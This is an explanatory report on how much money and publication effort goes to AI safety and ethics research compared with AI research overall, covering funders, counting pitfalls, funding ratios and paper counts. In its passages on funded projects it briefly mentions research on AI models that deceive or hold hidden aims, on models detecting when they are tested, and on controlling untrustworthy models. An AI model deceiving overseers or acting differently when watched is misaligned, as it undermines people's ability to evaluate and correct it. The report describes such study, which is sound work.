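# Funding for research on ethical AI compared with funding for AI research in general, and the role of charities and military sponsors

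## What counts as ethical AI research, and who can pay for it?

Ethical AI research is the study of ways to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from harming people. It includes engineering, such as checking whether a model does what its operators intend, and questions closer to law or philosophy, such as who answers for an algorithm's unfair decision or when an army may let a machine choose a target. Companies, charities, armed forces and civilian governments all pay for this work, but by most accounts they spend far more on research that makes AI more powerful.

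An early statement of the imbalance comes from Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a book that he first put online in 2014. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave one paragraph near the end, in section 11.2, to the question of who was paying. It contains five claims:

1. Universities, corporations and government laboratories fund and pursue AI research energetically.
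2. Ethical AI gets much less money and much less research.
3. The US Army Research Office and other military organisations pay for research on the ethics of military robots.
4. The most important source of funding and research on the general problem is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that lives mostly on charitable gifts.
5. Public awareness of the dangers should now turn into public funding.

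Hibbard gave no figures for any of this. His call for public money is also a recommendation, so evidence can show whether governments started paying but cannot settle whether they should. He was not a neutral observer of MIRI, which his title page lists as one of his two affiliations. He probably knew its position well and may have overrated its importance. He said little about companies as funders, mentioning only a committee on ethical AI at Google. His own research on the subject had no sponsor, and he lived on his pension.

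### The fields and their borders

Hibbard defined ethical AI as "the study of ways to avoid harm to humans". Researchers have since divided this work into two fields. AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. AI ethics research covers fairness, accountability, privacy and the social effects of AI, including its use in war. Capability research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems more powerful or more useful.

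In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to identify 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety terms, 2,959 matched only ethics terms, and 609 matched both. About 83% of the co-author links joined people from the same field. These counts don't measure funding, but the near-even split suggests that a funding total covering only safety could miss a large part of what Hibbard had in mind.

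Researchers in the two fields also disagree about resources. Roytburg and Miller describe a "distraction argument" from the ethics side that worry about unlikely catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems already harm. Engineers complain in return that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are hard to turn into changes to a model. If the distraction argument is right, more money for safety can mean less for ethics, and a single total for "ethical AI" would not show the loss.

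In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) found no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety, and proposed including any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. That would bring in bias and privacy, which safety organisations often treat as marginal, and it comes very close to Hibbard's definition. They care about the boundaries of the discipline because these affect whose work counts as expert and which priorities get attention, and funding bodies reinforce them. Their definition works well for deciding what deserves support, but it is harder to use for adding up past funding because it depends on a project's aim, which budgets seldom record.

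Some projects clearly count as safety, ethics or capability research. One safety project is Scientist AI, run by LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, one part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can inspect the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. For ethics, Katharine Webster of the University of Massachusetts Lowell reported two grants totalling $4.2 million from the US Army Research Office, which Hibbard also named. They fund a philosopher and a criminologist at the university to study AI in warfare and its psychological effects. For capability, *Energy-Based Reasoners* (2026) describes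 a way to train a model on puzzles such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. The model starts from random noise and improves its answer step by step by lowering a score that it learned in training.

Other projects have both safety and capability aims. The UK AI Security Institute is backing Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University, who work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method, Energy Conserving Descent, treats training as the frictionless motion of an object that grows heavier, and so slows down, as the model's errors shrink. The chance of reaching any given solution then follows a known formula, which might let developers steer training towards safer models. The project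 will also test whether a change to the model's attention blocks, the parts that determine which words are relevant to each other, can speed up training and improve performance.

In a related paper, *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026) added fixed biases to the attention blocks of a small model with 124 million parameters. Parameters in these blocks can normally rotate in some directions without altering the output, and the optimiser Energy Conserving Descent wastes motion on those rotations. By preventing them, the biases made the optimiser competitive with a leading one that needs more memory. They also made it easier to see which kinds of words a block was amplifying. In the introduction, the researchers cite the wish to "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence" as a motive.

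Critics call the abuse of this overlap "safetywashing", which means presenting a gain in capability as progress in safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) traces some of it to public relations and some to association, since people tend to count whatever a safety team releases as safety research. It recommends reporting how closely a measure of safety tracks general capability, and claiming progress only where safety improves by more than capability alone would explain. By that standard, the label on the Stanford project depends on its results, in particular on whether predictable training leads to practical control, but a funder has to choose the label before those results are known.

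### Those who pay and those who do the work

Eurostat's *R & D expenditure by source of funds* (2022) distinguishes between measuring research funding from reports by performers, who state what they received, and from reports by payers, who state what they provided. Hibbard's sentence about MIRI doesn't distinguish payers from performers, because it describes the institute as the main source of both "funding and research".

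There are four main kinds of funder. Companies pay their own research teams and sometimes outsiders. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million, including the California Institute of Technology. Charities pass on money from wealthy donors. Armed forces buy research through agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025) reports that DARPA gave a multiyear contract to Arizona State University and the University of New South Wales. Civilian governments pay through science ministries and research councils.

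The work happens mostly in universities, company teams and non-profit institutes. Some organisations both fund research and carry it out, such as the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that makes grants and employs more than 100 technical staff. When a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, pays its own safety researchers, it makes no grant, so a list of grants omits that spending, as it would omit Hibbard's pension.

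### One grant, from payer to researcher

The Alignment Project is a fund run by the UK AI Security Institute with money from several donors. It supports research on alignment, the part of safety research concerned with building AI that follows human intent and stays under human control. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page lists government, corporate and philanthropic backers, including the British, Canadian and Australian governments, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the foundation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI later added $7.5 million, which the charity Renaissance Philanthropy helped to administer. The UK government reported OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million and put the fund's new total at more than £27 million.

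The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. According to its *How to apply* page, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposal with a "research sponsor". A panel that excludes those sponsors then assesses the proposal, and each backer may also score applications by its own criteria. Successful applicants sign a funding agreement and receive some mix of cash, computing credits and expert advice. Payment comes monthly in arrears, after the researchers have reported on their milestones. Most projects last between six months and two years.

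One such grant went to Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany. The two-year grant will support five full-time researchers, who will study whether AI models can tell when someone is testing them (ELLIS Institute, 2026). The institute names the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the funder, so a survey of organisations that carry out research would count the grant as government money. However, about a fifth of the fund came from OpenAI. Backers can choose projects separately and set their own terms, so the Tübingen money may be purely public, but we can't tell from the fund's name.

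### Why the figures mislead

Headlines rarely distinguish between commitments, which are money promised, and disbursements, which are money paid. On the day the UK government announced £27 million, most of it had not yet reached researchers because it was paid in arrears. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is a far bigger example. The Associated Press (2025) reported that it had committed $25 billion to health research and to reducing the risks of AI, but did not say how quickly the money would be paid. By late September 2026 the Foundation had announced $815 million in specific commitments across all its programmes and disbursed nearly $200 million, according to press figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of donors from a grant-making platform.

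The gap appears in ordinary research statistics as well. For 2015, according to NCSES, the US government's statistics office for science, federal agencies reported $128.6 billion of support for research and development, while those who did the work reported spending $113.1 billion of federal money. GAO's *Research and Development Funding*, an audit for the US Congress, attributed a similar gap in 1998 mainly to comparing what agencies had obligated with what performers had spent, so the difference need not be missing money. International comparisons have the same weakness because OECD's *Government budget allocations for R&D* (2015) lets each country report outlays, authorisations or obligations, provided that it is consistent.

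Gifts of compute, the computing capacity that researchers need to train and study models, raise a different problem because they are hard to compare with cash. In October 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA committed compute "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Manifund leaves this out of its table of donations, which is sensible because a credit at list price may cost the donor much less than its face value and cannot be used to pay salaries. The UK government advertised up to £5 million in Amazon Web Services cloud credits alongside its cash grants when the Alignment Project opened. Amazon is one of the backers behind the £27 million, so part of that total may also be credits.

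Money that passes between funders can also be counted twice. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a charitable pool, made $2.77 million of grants through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026, and Manifund's total for the period was $7.05 million. Adding the two funders' totals may count the $2.77 million twice. Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder of AI safety, also gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Manifund warns about such double counting but judges that it does not much change the overall picture. That seems right for the field as a whole, where one donor gives far more than the others, but less so for the smaller funds.

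Labels are the hardest problem, because no accounting rule defines them. Schmidt Sciences now calls its AI safety programme "Science of Trustworthy AI", so anyone searching for the old name would think the programme had ended. Coefficient's giving for 2025 comes to $324.3 million counting only its main AI fund, or $409 million including a second fund for global catastrophic risks. Coefficient's own figure is $351 million for technical safety, security and training new researchers. The lowest and highest of these figures differ by about $85 million, which is more than Manifund records for any other funder on its list that year.

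## How does money for safety and ethics research compare with money for AI as a whole?

### Adding up the safety money

The entries in Manifund's table of AI safety funders, last updated on 1 November 2026, add up to about $566 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure combines gifts already made with plans for the rest of the year. The table doesn't list either total.

Coefficient Giving supplies 72% of the 2025 total, so the total's accuracy depends mostly on that one figure. Counting only Coefficient Giving's main AI fund would lower the total to about $480 million.

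The sum for 2026 is much less certain. The $1 billion listed for Coefficient is what it plans to allocate this year to all catastrophic risks, including those unrelated to AI. Its public records show about $287 million from its two relevant funds so far in 2026, and three large grants that it has announced but not entered in its database add roughly $240 million. Using this $527 million instead of the $1 billion lowers the sum for 2026 to about $1.38 billion, though Coefficient may make more grants before the year ends. Other rows are targets or estimates rather than records of grants. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and by November the foundation had not published a list of the AI grants behind it.

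Double counting matters much less. Lightcone Commons, BlueDot Impact, Manifund itself and the Transformative AI Fund all pass on other donors' money, but removing them would lower the 2026 total by $68 million, or less than 4%.

A bigger weakness is that much of this money doesn't pay for research. Manifund counts training courses, career grants and policy work along with experiments. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field with a database that runs to June 2026, lists about $764 million of individual grants. About $326 million of that went to "field-building", which covers fellowships, smaller funds and other infrastructure, but also the British government's AI taskforce. If field-building took the same share of the $566 million in 2025, about $325 million went to everything else.

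The table also has large gaps, with no rows for the safety teams inside AI companies, for governments, or for the foundations that mainly support AI ethics. It also omits some safety donors, such as the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Manifund notes below the table that the institute reported $7.08 million of grants for 2025. Government funding is harder to add because public bodies announce programmes that run for several years. *A genealogy of AI safety* lists about $309 million from five public funders in Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States over the whole period. Even if all of that had arrived in 2025, which it didn't, the year's total would rise only to about $875 million.

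### Money for AI as a whole

Most headlines about AI spending report what investors put into AI companies. The data company Crunchbase counted $211 billion in 2025, up from $114 billion in 2024 and $65 billion in 2023, according to TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026). Crowdfund Insider's *Venture Capital Rebound in Past Year Driven by AI and Mega-Rounds* (2026) gives higher figures from its competitor CB Insights, at $226 billion, and the PitchBook data in GamesBeat's *Global VC deals grew in 2025, thanks to AI investments* work out at about $270 billion. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the highest figure, $344.7 billion in private investment.

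These trackers' totals for the same year differ by more than 60%, partly because they define "AI company" and "investment" differently. Stanford HAI includes private equity as well as venture capital, for any AI company that has raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Its wider total for corporate investment, $581.7 billion, adds takeovers, minority stakes and public offerings. Takeovers account for $214 billion of that, but this money goes to the acquired companies' previous owners and doesn't necessarily fund any research.

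Investment is also a poor measure of research because a company that raises $2 billion may spend it on salespeople or servers, or may not have spent it yet. Investment trackers miss research that Google or Microsoft pays for out of its own revenue, as well as most state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government investment funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, none of which appears in its private investment totals.

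Capital spending on buildings and equipment fills part of that gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376.1 billion in 2025, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI*, which takes the figure from company filings. The filings don't separate AI data centres from others, and most of the AI equipment probably isn't for frontier research. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the leading labs probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, and those labs need some of their share to serve customers.

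Official statistics also suggest that little capital spending goes on research. American companies that did or funded research spent $910 billion on capital in 2023, and only $38 billion of it, or 4%, went on assets for research and development, according to NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion*. Those figures cover every industry, and the share could well be higher at a cloud company with an AI laboratory, but counting the whole $376 billion as AI research would still greatly overstate research spending.

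Adding Crunchbase's figure to the capital spending gives $587 billion, but this total isn't very meaningful because it counts some dollars twice. AI start-ups spend much of their investors' money on renting computers from these same four companies, which can then use the income to build more data centres.

The best source on research spending itself is the US government's survey of businesses. Companies performed $64.8 billion of AI research and development in the United States in 2023 and paid for $62.4 billion of it themselves, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. The total was $20.6 billion in 2020, according to NCSES's *Companies with domestic R&D paid for by the company and others*. It rose to $28.9 billion in 2021 and $37.0 billion in 2022, according to the NCSES tables for those years. AI's share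 of all business research and development rose from about 4% in 2020 to 9% in 2023.

This estimate is much closer to what Hibbard meant by "AI research", but it covers one country and is now about three years old. More than half of it comes from statistical adjustments for companies that did not answer. The survey also includes companies in any industry that say they do AI research. Food manufacturers reported $222 million of AI research in 2022, about twice the best available estimate of safety grants worldwide in 2024.

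There is no matching figure for 2025. If spending had kept growing at about 46% a year, its average rate for 2020 to 2023, it would have reached roughly $139 billion. This extrapolation may be too low, because one company's spending can now noticeably change the total. R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion for the first half of 2026 alone.

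### The ratios

Dividing each of these amounts by the $566 million of safety giving produces very different answers for the same year.

| What safety money is compared with, 2025 | Amount | Safety share | One dollar in |
|---|---|---|---|
| US business research and development in AI (extrapolated) | $139 billion | 0.41% | 245 |
| Investment in AI companies, Crunchbase | $211 billion | 0.27% | 373 |
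| Private AI investment, Stanford HAI | $345 billion | 0.16% | 609 |
| Capital spending of four companies | $376 billion | 0.15% | 664 |
| Corporate AI investment including takeovers, Stanford HAI | $582 billion | 0.10% | 1,027 |
| Crunchbase figure plus capital spending | $587 billion | 0.10% | 1,037 |

Hibbard compared research funding with research funding, so the first row is nearest to his claim. The last row, about one dollar in a thousand, is the popular comparison. Its arithmetic is correct, but it compares grants for researchers, students and policy analysts with share purchases and data centres.

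Even the first row may understate safety's relative share. Of the money American businesses count as research and development, 79% goes to development, which means turning existing knowledge into new or better products, and only 21% goes to basic or applied research. If AI spending divides in the same way, the research part would have been about $29 billion in 2025, and safety giving would equal one dollar in 52 of that amount. This estimate relies on an extrapolation and an assumption, and it overstates safety's share by comparing worldwide giving, including fellowships, with research in one country. Still, someone defending the industry could arrive at it in good faith.

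Reasonable estimates of safety's share of AI funding therefore range from one in 50 to one in 1,000, depending on the purpose of the comparison. Someone worried that society is building powerful systems much faster than it learns to control them has good reason to include data centres, because they determine how many systems people can train and use. If the concern is where scientists spend their time, data centres are mostly irrelevant and it would be better to count researchers. There is no single correct denominator, but safety gets a small fraction by any reasonable one.

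According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final training runs for models it released. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and other research. Safety grants from all the main funders that year came to about $111 million, so OpenAI spent about 45 times as much on research compute, not counting salaries. Some of that compute was presumably used for safety research.

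### Counting the companies' own safety teams

Every ratio so far leaves out the safety researchers whom AI companies employ. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of donors and grants that he updated in January 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated what these researchers cost in 2023 at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller start-up. He guessed that each company had between 5 and 40 people working on safety, and multiplied the size of each team by a typical salary. He then doubled the result to cover offices, benefits and computing, a rule of thumb drawn from the tax returns of two non-profits. His estimate was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

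Without the company teams, McAleese's figures for 2023 add up to about $93 million, excluding $20 million that companies promised in the last quarter and mostly paid later. Adding the teams raises the total to $125 million. That is about one dollar for every 517 spent on American business research, which totaled $64.8 billion, compared with about one for every 695 without the teams. McAleese thought his estimate was probably too low, because a company like OpenAI spends far more on computing per researcher than a non-profit does.

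The teams have grown since then, although perhaps not by much. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March 2026, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people working on safety at AI companies "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". If that means 300 people at $600,000 each, the highest cost per employee in McAleese's model, they would cost $180 million a year. Including this raises the 2025 ratio from one in 1,037 to one in 787 on the widest denominator, and from one in 245 to one in 186 on the research denominator.

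Headcount may be the wrong measure, though, because modern safety experiments can need a lot of compute, and a company can also count work on making its models reliable as safety work. If a tenth of Anthropic's research budget counted as safety, that would be about $1.9 billion a year, more than the entire 2026 column of Manifund's table. The tenth is arbitrary, but it shows how one company's decision about what to count as safety could affect the total more than all the charities in the field combined.

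The claim that safety gets "less than 1%" is very likely true of all AI spending, but much less certain for research spending. For safety to reach 1% of the combined $587 billion in 2025, company teams would have had to spend about $5.3 billion on top of what donors gave. To reach 1% of the $139 billion for research, they would have needed only about $800 million, which they quite possibly spent if computing is counted generously.

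### No total exists for AI ethics

Nobody appears to have published a total for any year's spending on AI ethics research. McAleese left out fairness, privacy, ethics and disinformation because he wanted to measure work on risks from very advanced AI. The American business survey asks companies how much AI research they do, but not what it is about.

Total funding for AI ethics research would also be difficult to calculate, because a philosopher or lawyer who writes about algorithms may work on an ordinary university salary, with no grant that names AI. Safety funding is easier to add up, because most of the known giving comes from a few large donors with public databases.

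The figure for ethics research is missing, but papers on ethics and safety are about equally numerous at the conferences that Roytburg and Miller examined. If ethics research also received about as much money as safety research, adding it would double the sum for 2025 to $1.13 billion, or one dollar in about 520 of the combined investment and capital spending. This assumption is shaky, because ethics papers often need no expensive computing and may cost much less to produce. But even if ethics received ten times as much as safety, the two fields together would amount to about 1% of the combined spending, or 4.5% of the estimate for research, and Hibbard's claim that ethical AI gets much less money than AI in general would still hold.

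### How the ratio has changed

People have been estimating total funding for AI safety research since at least 2017, and McAleese collected the early estimates. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, put the total at about $9 million for 2017. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in the effective altruism movement spent about $40 million in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated between $10 million and $50 million for 2020.

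Stanford HAI's series on corporate AI investment goes back to 2013, and all of these figures can be compared with it. The series includes takeovers, so the size of the ratio between safety and ethics funding and corporate investment means little, but whether it rises or falls is informative.

| Year | Safety money | Source of the estimate | Corporate AI investment | One dollar in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
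| 2017 | $9 million | Centre for Effective Altruism | $53.7 billion | 6,000 |
| 2019 | $40 million | 80,000 Hours | $103.3 billion | 2,600 |
| 2023 | $93 million | McAleese, without company teams | $201.0 billion | 2,150 |
| 2024 | $111 million | McAleese, without company teams | $253.0 billion | 2,300 |
| 2025 | $566 million | Manifund | $581.7 billion | 1,000 |

Safety's share appears to have grown about sixfold in eight years, but the 2017 starting figure is doubtful. *A genealogy of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave $43.2 million to technical safety that year, nearly five times the Centre for Effective Altruism's total for the whole field. Most of the difference is one grant of $30 million for the general support of OpenAI. In 2017 a donor could reasonably see that as a gift to safety, but OpenAI has since become one of the largest AI developers,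 and with hindsight the grant looks at least as much like support for capability research. If all $43.2 million counts, the ratio for 2017 was already one in about 1,240, and safety's share has grown very little since.

The fivefold jump between 2024 and 2025 is also exaggerated, though charities clearly did give a lot more in 2025. The figure for 2024 comes from a table that McAleese posted under *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, and he counted much less than Manifund does. He credited the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, with $13.2 million for AI safety, while the fund's own chart shows $41 million of giving for all purposes that year. He did not list Longview, which gave under $30 million. Correcting for those two alone could bring 2024 up to about $170 million. Coefficient's row is harder to correct, because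 McAleese counted $63.6 million of its safety grants in 2024, whereas Manifund counted everything from two funds for 2025.

Another reader of McAleese's post had earlier projected $189 million for 2024. That projection included $30 million for company teams, $20 million from the British government and $30 million from the Future of Life Institute, though the reader doubted that the institute would spend that much. Two well-informed people therefore differed by 70% in their estimates, even though the field is small enough for one person to know most of the donors.

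*A genealogy of AI safety* gives a different series, in which funding looks almost flat in the later years. Its grants average about $21 million a year for 2014 to 2019, $121 million for 2022 and 2023, and $134 million from 2024 to the middle of 2026. It concludes that government money "quietly overtook philanthropy around 2023", but this is probably an artefact of the method. The database includes only grants that can be listed individually and leaves out donors' annual totals. Its $335 million for the latest two and a half years is well below what Manifund records for 2025 alone, and three-quarters of Manifund's figure comes from a single charity.

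Both safety funding and overall AI spending have grown rapidly in 2026. Investment in AI companies reached about $488 billion in the first three quarters, according to Crunchbase figures that include an estimate for the second quarter, and the four technology companies spent $496.7 billion on capital. AIAIAI.FYI assumes that the last quarter will match the third, which would bring the year's total to about $1.29 trillion, 2.2 times the total for 2025. On Manifund's figures, safety funding would be 3.3 times its 2025 level, or about one dollar for every 700 spent on AI. With the narrower figure for Coefficient, it would be only 2.4 times its 2025 level, and the ratio would be about one to 930, close to the year before.

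## What share of published AI research is about safety or ethics?

Companies and universities rarely publish what they spend on safety or ethics, but anyone can count the papers their researchers publish. A count of papers includes ethics research and work done on ordinary university salaries, which the funding totals leave out.

A paper count is only a rough guide to spending, though, because it weighs an expensive experiment the same as a cheap essay and leaves out unpublished work. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that big technology companies had been releasing fewer papers since ChatGPT arrived and were keeping most breakthroughs to themselves. Companies have more reason to hide what makes their models powerful than what makes them safe. If they withhold more of their work on power than on safety, safety's share of published papers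 will be higher than its share of all research.

### The Emerging Technology Observatory's counts

The largest counts come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), was based on groups of papers that cite one another. Toner and Acharya found 42 groups of mostly AI papers in which at least 5% of papers used certain safety keywords. After reading samples, they kept eight groups containing 15,197 papers. They looked only for work on robustness (whether a system fails on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (how a model works inside) and reward learning (how a model can learn what people want). They left out legal and social research, and their method also misses any safety paper whose citations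 place it in a group about something else.

ETO instead uses a classifier, a program that sorts papers one at a time. According to ETO's *Documentation*, its database holds more than 280 million scholarly articles. One set of models identifies AI articles from their English titles and abstracts, and another model then identifies which of those concern safety. To build the safety model, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as relevant or not. They also wrote 83 simple rules, mostly keyword searches, used them to label thousands of articles automatically, and trained the model on those labels.

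In ETO's test, the model found 79.8% of the safety articles, and 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety. These errors partly cancel out, so the model would flag about 109 articles for every 100 that were about safety. However, judging by ETO's scores, roughly 30% of the test articles were about safety, far more than in AI research generally, so false alarms could make up a larger share of the real count. People also find the task hard. When other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles, the two sets of labels agreed only 75% of the time.

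ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The number published each year grew by 315% over that period. AI research as a whole came to about 1.2 million articles, and its annual output grew by 121%, according to ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The 2% figure is an average for the whole period. Safety articles grew faster than the field, so their annual share almost doubled between 2017 and 2022.

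ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Output grew by 312% over that period, but safety's share of AI research was still about 2%. The newest tables on ETO's *AI safety* page, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with American authors. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's matching figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles, which would put safety's share at 3%. Some of the increase from 2% may be artificial because ETO changed its data sources in October 2025.

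A 3% share, though small, is larger than that of some established specialities. For the same six years, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports roughly 23,000 articles on autonomy, including self-driving technology, which is less than half the safety total.

American researchers devote a larger share of their AI work to safety than Chinese researchers do. Semafor reported that safety made up 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. The shares calculated from ETO's newest tables are 4.5% and 1.5%. China is catching up. Its safety output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, three times as fast as its AI output overall, while American safety output grew by 66%. All these figures cover only research with English titles or abstracts, and ETO's database lacks many journals published in China.

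America's share of the world's safety articles was 40% in ETO's first study, 30% in the update and 21% in the newest tables. Changes in the data probably explain much of this fall, as many articles have no record of where their authors work. The percentages imply that the number of American articles fell from about 13,500 for 2018–2023 to 11,829 for 2019–2024, even though the later period drops a year with few articles and adds one with many.

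ETO also warns that military and commercial research "may never be written up in open sources". Its list of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes the German engineering company Robert Bosch, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The list is therefore a poor guide to which companies do the most safety research.

There is little sign that funding biased the count toward understating safety's share. Semafor reports that CSET has received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and a donor that supports AI safety may welcome evidence that others neglect it. But ETO deliberately chose a broad definition, which makes safety's share look larger.

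### Papers at three leading conferences

Another count covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading conferences on machine learning. For *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, researchers collected all 55,794 papers that the conferences accepted from 2019 onwards, up to ICML 2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read each title and abstract and chose one of four classes:

- AI safety, which the researchers describe as "frontier & misalignment"
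- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

The model labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety. The definition of safety focused on the most capable models and on models that act against their developers' intentions. Interpretability was the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by training methods for alignment, with 457. Only nine papers dealt with control, or preventing harm from a model that may be untrustworthy, and three with biological risks.

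The researchers revised their instructions to the model until they thought the results were fair, and they published its reasoning for every paper. But they did not report an error rate measured against human readers, and they call the border between safety and the neighbouring classes "inherently fuzzy". The 4.2% could easily be a percentage point too high or too low.

The table shows their results alongside those of Stanford HAI, which used keywords to find papers on "security and safety" at the same three conferences and three others.

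| Year | Papers accepted at the three conferences | Labelled as safety | Share | Stanford HAI's "security and safety" papers, six conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 162 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 168 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 215 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 285 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 276 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 521 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 641 |
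| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | not yet counted |

The share rose about 25-fold, from 0.3% to 8.3%, but the 2019 figure is based on just nine papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the actual increase was half as large. Stanford HAI found 162 papers in 2019. The three extra conferences account for some of the difference, but the definition probably matters more. Much of the older security research dealt with image recognition, such as stickers that make a computer mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. A keyword search for security would find these papers, but a model used to identify "frontier" risks might well exclude them.

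Between 2019 and 2025, Stanford HAI's count grew fourfold and the other count grew 83-fold. Both jumped in 2024, so the recent surge in safety papers is very likely real, but its size is much less certain.

### Why the counts differ

ETO's 2% and the conferences' 8.3% differ mostly because they cover different years. From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were about safety. ETO's newest tables imply about 3% for the same years.

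The two projects also searched different sets of papers. ETO covers AI articles from every discipline, including robotics and computer vision, whether or not a selective journal or conference accepted them. The three conferences reject at least 70% of submissions and concentrate on machine learning. Neither group ran its classifier on the other's papers, so it isn't possible to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the choice of papers rather than the definition.

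Whether a paper on fairness counts as safety research depends on the definition. Suppose researchers find that a credit-scoring model wrongly rejects more applicants of one race, and they retrain it to remove the difference. ETO's *How we define AI safety* covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. Where the designers haven't stated their intentions, ETO assumes reasonable ones. For example, it says people who design credit-scoring algorithms presumably don't want illegal racial discrimination. The bias is therefore an unwanted effect, and the paper counts as safety under ETO's definition. The three-conference count would put the same paper under ethics and fairness, so it would not be included in the 2,328.

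ETO normally leaves out arguments about what fairness means, such as a philosopher's paper on which idea of fairness lenders ought to adopt. It also leaves out most work on privacy in machine learning, such as a way to train a credit model without exposing applicants' records. ETO's figure therefore covers safety and the engineering side of ethics, while the conference figure covers a narrower kind of safety and no ethics. Hibbard's "ethical AI" would include all of these papers, so both figures are too low to test his claim.

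### Counts of ethics papers

Stanford HAI's tally of "responsible AI" papers, which includes the security and safety papers in the table, is the closest thing to a recent count of ethics papers. Stanford HAI counted 1,521 at six conferences in 2025, up from 1,278 the year before. Of the 2025 papers, 462 concerned fairness and bias, 248 privacy and data governance, 405 transparency and explainability, and 641 security and safety, with some papers in more than one group. Fairness and privacy together make at most 710 papers, so ethics and safety are close to equal in number, as Roytburg and Miller also found with a different method. This comparison leaves out transparency papers, which could belong to either field.

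Responsible AI made up about 8% of papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025. This may be an underestimate, because the keywords matched only 55% of papers at AIES and 67% at FAccT, the other two conferences, which are devoted to research on the ethics and social effects of AI. If the search also missed a third of relevant papers at the general conferences, the real share there would be nearer 12%, unless false matches offset some of the missed papers.

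Stanford HAI reports that the 8% share has been flat since 2019, while the other count shows safety's share rising from 0.3% to 6.1% at three of the same conferences. Both can be right if research on language models has replaced older work on robustness, which Stanford HAI counts and the other project mostly doesn't. If so, the dangers researchers study have changed more than the share of their effort that goes to studying danger.

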